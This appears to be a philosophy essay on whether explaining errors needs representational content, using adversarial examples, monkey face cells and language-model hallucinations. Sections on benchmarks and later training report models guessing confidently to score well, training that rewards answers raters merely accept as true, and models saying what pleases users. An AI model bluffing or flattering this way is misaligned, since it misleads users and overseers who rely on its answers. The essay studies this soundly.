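An image with 4 units of evidence for a cat and 4.1 for a dog gives network A the total (4, 4.1). The cat scores 4 and the dog 4.1, so A correctly answers "dog". Adding 1 unit of evidence for a horse changes the total to (3.4, 3.3), because the horse's direction happens to lower the dog's score by 0.8 and the cat's by 0.6. A now answers "cat", although there is still more evidence for a dog than for anything else.

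Network B makes the same mistake. Its total for the altered image is (−3.3, 3.4), which again gives the cat 3.4 and the dog 3.3. Each number in B's column differs from the one in the same place in A's, but B's directions are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so they overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues prove that networks related by such a rotation are most vulnerable to the same alterations.

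They also show that the training data can produce this match. In artificial tasks where the inputs varied independently, different networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over between them. When they made the inputs correlate in a fixed cycle, the networks developed nearly the same arrangement, and 98% carried over.

Facchin asks that identical errors come with mathematical contents that are identical or "at least relevantly similar". In these networks, the similarity lies in the overlaps, which are mathematical facts, and the correlations in the data explain that similarity.

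The pattern is less consistent in real classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed an image classifier's ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's effect on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that such overlap may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that no explanation is widely accepted and that they can't yet control the overlap directly in real networks. So Egan has a good model of how different networks could come to share errors, but not a full account of why large ones do.

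### Does *false* content help?

Even if Facchin is right that the explanation needs cognitive content, it may not need false content. Suppose we say that an inner state of the classifier represents the texture that usually goes with dogs. The altered cat has that texture, so the state is accurate. We introduce a falsehood only when we gloss the final output as *this is a dog*, and by then we have already explained the output.

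The gloss also groups together errors that have different causes. Whenever a network labels a cat "dog", we can say that it has misrepresented a cat as a dog. But Crawford and colleagues found that when someone flips, crops, rotates or recolours the image a little, ordinary adversarial examples, most of which exploit features of the data, kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while those designed not to affect other networks went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. To predict which errors will persist, we need to know whether the adversarial alteration exploits a regularity in the data, and we can't learn that from the false content *dog*.

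Facchin's other example gives content a more natural role. Facchin describes *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a machine would give. In every experiment, people picked the machine's label at rates well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks fail to distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* something. For example, a plush toy can look like a tiger without anyone thinking it is one.

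This is a helpful way to think about the errors. It also limits what invisible textures can explain, because people must have seen something in those images that suggested the label. But a classifier with a fixed list of object names can't answer "it looks like a tiger, but it's a toy". If the list contains "tiger" and nothing closer, a person who had to choose from it might give the same answer without being wrong about the toy. The people in the experiments similarly chose the machine's label without believing it. So the task and the list of labels could produce the shared answer without any false representation of a tiger.

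The best evidence for content comes from networks trained on adversarial examples to make them more resistant. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that such networks rely on parts of objects more than on local texture or background, and that images made to fool them also fool many other networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks carried over only weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between resistant ones. The easiest way to say what these networks share is to name something in the world, such as a dog's head. Egan would call this a convenient gloss on a regularity that the networks all respond to. A realist can fairly ask why the gloss is so much easier to state than the regularity. The reason may be that dogs' heads are themselves a regularity in photographs, one that people already have a name for.

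### Face cells in monkeys

Heemskerk draws on neuroscience to argue for content, and accepts Egan's conditions for including it in the theory proper. Content must help distinguish one kind of state from another, so that a change in content would change the system itself. A natural relation, rather than the needs of people trying to communicate, must also determine what the content is.

Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in the macaque brain that respond to faces. The researchers marked landmarks, such as the outline and the positions of the eyes, on 200 photographs of faces. They used these to derive 25 numbers that describe a face's *shape*. Another 25 describe its *appearance*, such as the texture and colour of the skin. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* repeats the analysis on artificial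 networks. It explains that the appearance numbers come from images warped so that their landmarks line up, which removes differences in shape.

Chang and Tsao then generated new faces by choosing the 50 numbers at random, and recorded how the cells responded. They found that each cell's response is roughly a weighted sum. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes it as

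r = c · f + c₀

where f lists the face's 50 numbers, c lists the cell's weights and c₀ is a constant. A cell responded to about six of the dimensions on average. Cells in the middle face areas mostly responded to shape, and those in an area further forward mostly to appearance. From the activity of about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face that a monkey was looking at with high accuracy.

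Suppose a face is reduced to one number for shape and one for appearance, and c₀ is 5. A cell with weights (2, 0) responds to the face (3, 1) with 11, and a cell with weights (0, 2) responds with 7. If the face's appearance changes from 1 to 4, the shape cell still responds with 11, but the appearance cell responds with 13.

Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same mathematical function, a dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be using content to tell them apart. Someone might object that the weights differ. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights, and that they make sense only because they describe how a cell responds to features of real faces.

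But "twice the first number plus 5" and "twice the second number plus 5" are different mathematical functions of the same face. Heemskerk is right that this difference alone wouldn't tell us how monkeys recognize faces. We also need to know that the first number measures shape. That fact seems to belong in Egan's ecological component, which covers what states correlate with in the world. But Heemskerk puts *face* in the ecological component and treats *shape* as content, because mere correlation is too permissive. Faces correlate with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognizing faces.

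Heemskerk proposes limiting a cell's content to what earlier cells can detect and later cells can *decode*, meaning recover from its activity. Imagine a cell that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but later cells respond in the same way to any rate of 50 or more. A researcher could use the cell's activity to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so on Heemskerk's view the difference between them is not part of the content. This account improves on bare correlation and doesn't depend on what researchers find useful. But content defined this way consists of causal facts about what a cell responds to and what responds to the cell, so Egan could add it to the theory proper without adding anything that can be false.

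Decoding could nevertheless supply a standard for error. Suppose random noise makes the shape cell fire at 13 when the face's shape is 3. A later stage that decodes the cell's firing rate by the usual rule would get (13 − 5)/2 = 4, which is wrong by 1. The size of the error doesn't depend on whether we find shape interesting.

Chang and Tsao's results don't test this idea. Chang and Tsao estimated each cell's weights by averaging over many faces, which treats an odd response as noise rather than as a mistake about a face. Heemskerk acknowledges that the study mainly shows what researchers can decode, and that further tests are needed to show whether the monkey's brain decodes the same information. The study is good evidence of a detailed correlation, but not good evidence that a false state of these cells ever explained a monkey's mistake.

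Other findings make the assigned content less certain. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a commentary on the study, reject the claim that it "cracked the code" for recognizing individuals. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports that cells in the forward areas respond mostly to local features, such as the eyes or mouth, and very little to combinations of them. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, face cells change their weights about 100 milliseconds after an image appears. The weights first suit telling faces from other objects, then telling one face from another. The same firing rate could therefore be accurate at first about whether a face is present and, a moment later, wrong about whose face it is. A realist can allow for this if cells later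 in the pathway switch at the same time, but we would need to know that they do before counting the errors.

### Can we find the vehicles without content?

Heemskerk tries to show that content belongs in a finished theory. Mace and Roskies argue that researchers couldn't produce one without content, because they find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with a supposed content. As researchers revise that content, they may also change what they count as the vehicle, for instance from how often a cell fires to when it fires, or from a single cell to a population.

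Suppose a cell fires ten times in a tenth of a second whether an edge is on the left or the right. A researcher who counts the spikes finds no difference. But eight of the spikes come in the first half of that time when the edge is on the left, and only two do when it is on the right. The researcher has reason to treat the timing as the vehicle, and would never have found it without asking about the edge. Mace and Roskies therefore think it is "just a verbal maneuver" to place content outside the theory. They accept that a complete theory might describe what the tissue does in purely causal terms, but think this ignores how scientists arrive at the theory.

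In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the position of the edge is an experimental variable, which helps determine content but isn't itself content. A provisional content may help researchers find a vehicle, but that doesn't make the content an essential property of the vehicle.

Egan's reply works for the cell that responds to edges. The researcher put the edge there and knows which side it is on, so the search requires only a correlation with the edge's actual position. The researcher never has to suppose that the cell's activity is false.

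Trials on which the animal makes a mistake are more favourable to Mace and Roskies. Suppose the edge is on the left in 100 trials and a monkey reports "right" in 20 of them. If the spikes in those 20 trials have the timing usual for an edge on the right, the activity matches the monkey's answer, and something went wrong at or before that stage. If they have the timing usual for an edge on the left, the mistake probably arose later. A researcher who thinks of the activity as possibly *mistaken* will know to look at these trials. But the comparison uses only the edge's position, the spikes and the answer, so Egan can describe the result without calling any of the activity false.

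### Experiments that could separate the explanations

For classifiers, the most useful experiment would keep the categories the same and change the regularities. Researchers could train two networks to recognize dogs from collections of photographs with different brittle textures, check that both do equally well on new photographs, and then test whether images made to fool one network also fool the other. If shared regularities cause shared errors, far fewer errors should carry over than between networks trained on similar collections. If the networks gave the same wrong labels just as often, Facchin would have a much stronger case that explaining the errors requires mentioning what the networks represent.

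The researchers would have to identify the relevant regularities beforehand. Otherwise Egan could respond to any shared error by saying that the collections must have had something else in common. Removing brittle features is also difficult. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on images meant to contain only robust features, brittle ones re-emerged. Under one attack, that network labelled only 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks.

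A single false content might predict several of a monkey's mistakes. Suppose that noise leads later cells to decode a face's shape as 4 when it is really 3, and the monkey then matches it to a face whose shape is 4. If the monkey also treats the face as a 4 in a new task, such as choosing the wider of two faces, the false content has predicted an error that nobody had yet traced through the brain. Egan could still explain both mistakes by finding the connections through which the same activity affects both tasks. But researchers would have a practical reason to speak of misrepresentation before they had found those connections. If the mistakes in the two tasks varied independently, saying that the cells misrepresented the face's shape would predict no more than the separate causes of each mistake.

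## Language-model hallucinations as failures of fit

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, make mistakes that are in one way easier to study than a monkey's, because engineers can inspect every number involved. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

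Researchers call a language model's output a *hallucination* when it is fluent and stated as fact but is false or unsupported. To apply Egan's account, we need to know what mathematical function the model computes and what task someone wants it to do.

### From a text to a list of probabilities

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, puts these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a score for every token that might come next. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. So the function it computes takes a text as its argument and gives a probability for each possible next token. A separate step picks one token, often at random in line with the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer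 is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Because the picking is random, the same function can lead to three different birthdays for the same question.

Suppose a model is completing "was born in" with a month, and only three months have a real chance. July has a score of 2, June 1 and October 0. To convert the scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives July 0.67, June 0.24 and October 0.09. If the person was born in October, the model will name the wrong month 91% of the time, even though its arithmetic is correct. Now suppose a faulty chip raises October's score from 0 to 3. October's probability becomes 0.67, so the model is right more often because of a miscomputation.

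The right description is less obvious when the question is itself about a calculation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Calling this a miscount is questionable, because the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, and the arithmetic it performs on them doesn't reliably count letters. Unlike the drinker who overshot the cup, who failed to exercise a competence, this model seems to lack the relevant competence. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word letter by letter in its written reasoning and gets the correct answer, 1.

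### Four standards for one answer

"3 July" is a false answer because of what the words mean in English and when Kalai was born. A researcher can't change that by choosing a different gloss. But a system can produce a false sentence without failing, as a photocopier does when it accurately copies one. To say that the model went wrong, we need a standard for it, and there are at least four candidates.

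Suppose that seven in ten of the texts used in training repeat a common misconception, and that a user asks about the subject:

| Standard | What counts as success | Repeating the misconception | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting training text | Giving a high probability to the words that actually come next | Success, since most of the texts continue this way | Failure, if the texts rarely continue this way |
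| Earning reward in later training | Producing answers that human raters would prefer | Success, if the raters share the misconception | Failure, if the raters want a full answer |
| Scoring on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) | Matching the answer key | Failure | Failure on most benchmarks |
| Answering the user truly | Telling the user how things are | Failure | No answer, but no falsehood either |

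Egan's account is compatible with all four. The theory proper describes the same function whichever task we choose, but the misconception is a failure of fit only for some tasks.

The first standard conflicts sharply with the last. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers adjust the model to reduce its *loss*, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the misconception and the truth are single tokens, and the misconception comes next 70% of the time, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the misconception 0.01 and the truth 0.99 has an average loss of 3.23, so pretraining would push that model towards repeating the misconception.

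Some researchers have used the training text as the standard for hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical framework, due to Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents might produce. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. So a true statement about someone too obscure for Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, and an error copied from Wikipedia doesn't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) instead defines a hallucination as a confident answer that isn't true.

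Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, also treat truth in language models as relative to the training data, and develop a consensus-based theory of truth for them. This may suit someone who wants to explain how the models generate text, but not a user who misses a train because the documents agreed on the wrong departure time.

### Why true training text still leads to false answers

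Kalai and colleagues prove that when some facts follow no pattern, a model that predicts well tends to produce some false statements, even if it was trained only on true ones.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write *err* for the probability that the model produces an error. Then they set up a quiz. Half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half are errors chosen at random from E. The question each time is "Is it valid?" Any language model can take this quiz if we count it as answering "yes" whenever it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Writing err_IIV for the share of the quiz it gets wrong, they show that

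err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

A model can get a quiz item wrong in two ways. If it accepts an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the quiz, so it will produce the error at least that often. If it rejects a valid text, it gives that text very little probability. The missing probability goes either to errors or to texts above the threshold, which the model then produces more often than the source does. The last term, δ, measures this mismatch as the difference between how often texts above the threshold occur in the model's output and in the source.

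The result assumes that the source contains no errors and, for simplicity, that the set of plausible texts is finite. It doesn't depend on how the model works inside. It is of little use unless δ is small and errors far outnumber valid texts. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

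Suppose language models are asked for the birthday of someone who never appeared in their training data. The source answers such questions with the right date 80% of the time and with "I don't know" the other 20%. Those two answers are valid, and the other 364 dates are errors. One model matches the source's rate of "I don't know", giving that answer a probability of 0.2 and spreading the other 0.8 evenly over all 365 dates. Another model always answers "I don't know".

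| | Matches the source's habits | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the quiz it gets wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| δ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lower bound on errors | 0.795 | Below 0, so no constraint |
| Actual rate of errors | 0.798 | 0 |

Both models reject the right date, which makes up 40% of the quiz. The first therefore has to produce errors almost 80% of the time. The second avoids errors only by predicting the source badly. Pretraining would never leave it like that, because giving zero probability to a date that does appear makes the loss infinite. Predicting text can therefore conflict with producing true statements, even when every training text is true.

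Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucinations are inevitable. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how much a model has missed. If 20 of the first 100 birds on a walk belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet seen. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, called the *singleton rate* (sr), indicates how many facts the model never saw. A high rate is a problem because it suggests that many facts are missing from the training data, not because models forget what they have read once.

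Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, where each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it. With N training examples, and a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is only approximate. With a million examples and δ at 0, the formula guarantees errors of just 7.7%, though with 100 million it guarantees 18.0%.

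*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the paper, reports that follow-up experiments largely support the link between singletons and hallucinations. It also notes an exception, since models are known for inventing references even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. For example, three chatbots all gave a wrong title and year for Kalai's own dissertation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

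A trigram model, a much older kind of language model, shows how this can happen. It predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability each time. If it chooses only between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong half the time on average across the two prompts, however much text it was trained on. These errors occur even when the model computes its function correctly, because no function of only the previous two words fits the task.

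None of these proofs depends on what a model represents, which fits Egan's view. They also give no reason to put falsehoods in E. The main theorem holds for any division of plausible texts into two sets, so E could just as well contain impolite replies. Kalai and colleagues put falsehoods there because they want to explain falsehoods. A realist can accept this, because a theorem that holds for every possible standard leaves open whether training has given models one of those standards.

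### One guess and two scores

Later training is meant to reduce hallucinations, and it does eliminate some. Kalai and colleagues think the rest persist because of how people grade models.

Suppose a model has no evidence about a birthday and picks one of 365 dates. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the guess earns 1/365 on average, or about 0.003. Answering "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is slightly better. Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The average for guessing becomes

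1/365 − 3 × 364/365 ≈ −2.99

while "I don't know" still earns 0. The model computes the same function under both rules and picks the same false date. Only the standard has changed, and with it whether guessing was the right thing to do.

If a wrong answer loses L points and the chance of being right is p, a guess scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The chance of being right must therefore be above 50% for a guess to make sense with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, it makes sense to guess whenever there is any chance of being right.

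Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams. They found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

This shows that bluffing raises scores on most tests, but not that the tests are the reason models still bluff. A good test of that would be to train similar models under different scoring rules and compare them. The explanation is still plausible, because companies use these scores when deciding which methods and models to keep. So a change of standard can also lead, over time, to a change of function.

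### What counted as failure in 2026

The 2026 paper's measurements show how much depends on the standard. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They scored the answers first by accuracy, the percentage right, and then by *net score*, which subtracts the percentage wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses a net score. Kalai and colleagues then added a check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

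| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Right, with the check | Net score, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 43 | 61% | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 5 | 42% | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 2 | 36% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 7 | 34% | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last by accuracy but second by net score because it abstained on about a third of the questions. Kalai and colleagues warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison, since they ran the models on default settings. The effect of the check is more informative, because it lowered every model's accuracy and raised its net score. A company that cared only about accuracy would therefore have rejected the check.

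They also compared two smaller OpenAI models, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
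| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers rose by 55.9 points. This was an improvement by the standard in the instruction, but it would be much worse for anyone who relied on the answers.

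GPT-5-mini computed the same function throughout, but the instruction changed the function's input. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state their scoring rules in such instructions so that a model can respond to them. The standard then becomes part of the input and can affect what the model does, rather than existing only in an evaluator's mind. The frog's behaviour, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether a biologist is studying nutrition or vision.

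A model can respond to a standard without meeting it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four larger models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

These scoring rules affect only how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, whereas the choice between *edge* and *edgedow* determined whether a given state was mistaken at all. SimpleQA has one answer key, so a wrong date is wrong under every penalty. Interests therefore have less influence here than the changing rankings suggest. They would have more if we replaced the answer key with the Wikipedia standard, since that would change which answers are errors.

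### A standard that no user chooses

A realist will say that a model can have its own standard. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a language model a teleological function, much as natural selection gives one to a heart. Coelho Mollo has defended pragmatism about content elsewhere, but this argument relies on mainstream theories that appeal to causes and history.

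Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and carrying that information must have made the state useful in the past. Language models can meet the first condition because people who are in contact with the world wrote their training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have learned about it from others. They think a model's states can be about uranium in the same way, "irrespective of any interpreter's gloss".

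For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. The proximate function concerns only text. But in later training, human raters rank the model's answers by norms that usually include truthfulness, and the model changes to produce the kinds of answers they prefer. They conclude that the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements. If it answers "3 July" when the birthday is in autumn, it fails to perform this function and so misrepresents. It would still misrepresent if it were usually wrong, just as an animal that flees from every rustle is usually wrong about predators.

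On this view, the answer "3 July" is still a failure even if an evaluator doesn't penalise it. Users may have some influence over what counts as failure, however. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a prompt can give a model a temporary function. If someone lists a few colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code for cyan, success depends on what colour cyan actually is. The user sets that standard by writing the prompt, and a theorist who later explains the answer can't change it.

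### Does training select for truth?

Pretraining mostly doesn't give a model's states the function of tracking the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting tokens is, by its own standard, only about text. In a 2026 summary, they suggest more tentatively that it may be enough to produce this function in limited domains. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if its states keep track of the board. But the model has nothing comparable to keep track of that would help it predict the birthday of someone who isn't in the training text.

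Later training is more promising. Arai and Tsugawa set out the usual method, in which a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred. Engineers then adjust the language model to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model has moved from where it started, and β sets how much such movement costs. The best probability for each answer turns out to be proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

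Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.6 for "3 July" and 0.4 for "I don't know", and that β is 1. If the raters can't check the date and like a definite answer, they might give "3 July" a reward of 1 and "I don't know" a reward of 0. The probability of "3 July" then rises to 0.80. If the raters instead look up the date and give the false answer −1, its probability falls to 0.36. The answer is false in both cases, but its falsehood affects training only if the raters notice it.

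The training might have selected for *true* answers or for *answers that a rater would accept as true*. These usually coincide, but a convincing hallucination meets only the second standard. The choice is much like the one between *fly* and *small dark moving thing* for the frog. A realist can reply that raters were instructed to prefer true answers and that, when they checked an answer, they approved it because it was true. This reply is good for questions the raters could easily check, such as the capital of France, but weaker for obscure birthdays, where their approval may have had little to do with the truth.

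Benchmarks complicate the history further. If companies keep whichever models score highest for accuracy, they are selecting for guessing, and this selection is as real as the selection for truth. On Shea's account, a rat's state could meet the standard set by learning while failing the one set by evolution. Similarly, the answer "3 July" could fail in its function of telling the truth but still fulfill its function of getting the best score available without evidence.

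A reader of the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that people also tune ordinary industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and that in both cases people judge the success. The objection doesn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, because the raters' judgements helped cause the model's present states, whereas a later explainer's interests did not. It does mean that someone originally chose the standard of success, even if no current user did.

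One can also ask what the teleological function adds. Egan could include the whole history of training in the theory proper and explain the false date without saying that any state misrepresents a birthday. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a similar doubt about whether language models need to refer to the world to be as successful as they are. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a direct connection to things in the world is what matters, but argues that the problem of how models get one remains unsolved.

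Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts, because its training was so unlike a human life. If so, the state that leads to "3 July" might accurately represent something about how texts mention people. The English sentence would still be false, and the model would still have failed the user, but the error wouldn't be a false representation of Kalai's birthday inside the model.

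## Language-model hallucinations as false beliefs

A model that gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts doesn't seem to believe any of them. Other false answers are more consistent. Suppose a chatbot says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, though he was born in Honolulu. If the user asks which state he was born in, it says Illinois, and if the user wants to visit his birthplace, it suggests a flight to O'Hare. If a person did this, we would say they had a false belief about Obama, and we would expect them to get other questions about his childhood wrong too.

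The birthday and birthplace errors are both failures of fit, since the model computed its usual function each time and misinformed the user. But calling them both failures of fit doesn't distinguish the consistent mistake from the random one, and that difference matters to anyone who wants to predict or correct the model. The difference is the best reason for calling some hallucinations "beliefs", though it is harder to say whether models have anything that deserves the word.

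### From representation to belief

A belief about Obama presumably requires an internal state that represents him. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can exploit that information. Exploiting it enables behaviour that still works when circumstances change a little, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

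Othello-GPT, a small language model, seems to meet all four. Its developers trained it only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5, D6, C3, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts something from a model's internal numbers. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Yetman adds that the model can't just have memorized its games, because it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time after training that left out a quarter of the possible games.

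Yetman defines the information that a state R carries about a feature z as

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

where H(R) is our uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is what remains once we know z. Suppose a state is on when a certain square is black and off when it is white, and both are equally common. Knowing the colour reduces our uncertainty about the state from 1 bit to 0, so the state carries 1 bit about the square.

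However, a powerful enough probe might compute the board position from a record of the moves, even if the model never did. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) therefore stress a further test, in which researchers edit the numbers that seem to stand for a square and check whether the model's next move changes accordingly.

Unlike Dretske, Yetman doesn't require that a representation be able to misrepresent. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways will guide a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would, so accuracy alone can't explain success or failure. Yetman also leaves open whether any of a model's representations are beliefs.

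Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, but they are less sure about belief. Beliefs have to work with desires to guide action in a stable way, and a slight change in the wording of a question can completely change what a model does. They suggest two replies to this problem. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

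The first reply makes belief too easy to have. On this view, the model that gave three birthdays would have been three agents in turn, each convinced of a different date. To take this seriously, we would want each agent's answers about the person's age or star sign to fit its date.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for something more specific, an internal mark that a model puts on sentences it treats as true and uses in deciding what to write. They propose four conditions, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

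- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- *Coherence*: the marks fit together. If "Paris is in France" has the mark for truth, "Paris is not in France" should have the mark for falsehood, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its mark.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read the marks in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the marks affect the output as beliefs would. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers reverse the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the mark.

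None of these is enough alone. In any collection of settled facts, the true sentences are mostly ones that Westerners believe, and a mark for what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as a mark for truth. The two marks differ on popular misconceptions. A model that marks a misconception has made an error if the mark means *true*, but is right if it means *widely believed*.

Egan could accept some of this. Herrmann and Levinstein begin with what a model gets right and only then look for false beliefs, much as Egan begins with successful reaching. They also call uniformity a "pragmatic" requirement, because it makes the marks useful *for us*. A model that tracked truth one way for cities and another way for numbers might fail the requirement today and meet it once researchers had better tools, without any change in the model. A realist would probably want to drop uniformity and keep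 the other three conditions.

### Looking for a mark of truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal states, and the probes did very well. But Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements rather than truth itself.

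A later study, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem is more fundamental than negation. The researchers gave two open models 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted the wrong answers by their cause. They stopped the model from using the name while it chose the next word, and measured how much its probabilities shifted. They called a wrong answer an *associated* hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied on something it had learned about the person. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*.

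| | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Obama studied in Chicago | Obama was born in Chicago | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland |
| Number from LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| How well detectors separate them from correct answers | | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training to refuse them | | 33% | 82% |

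Each detection score is the probability that a detector rates a random hallucination as more likely to be a hallucination than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

Their method guarantees some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers, because they identified these hallucinations by how heavily the model relied on the name. They acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity when they disrupted the model's states in ways they had not used to identify the hallucinations.

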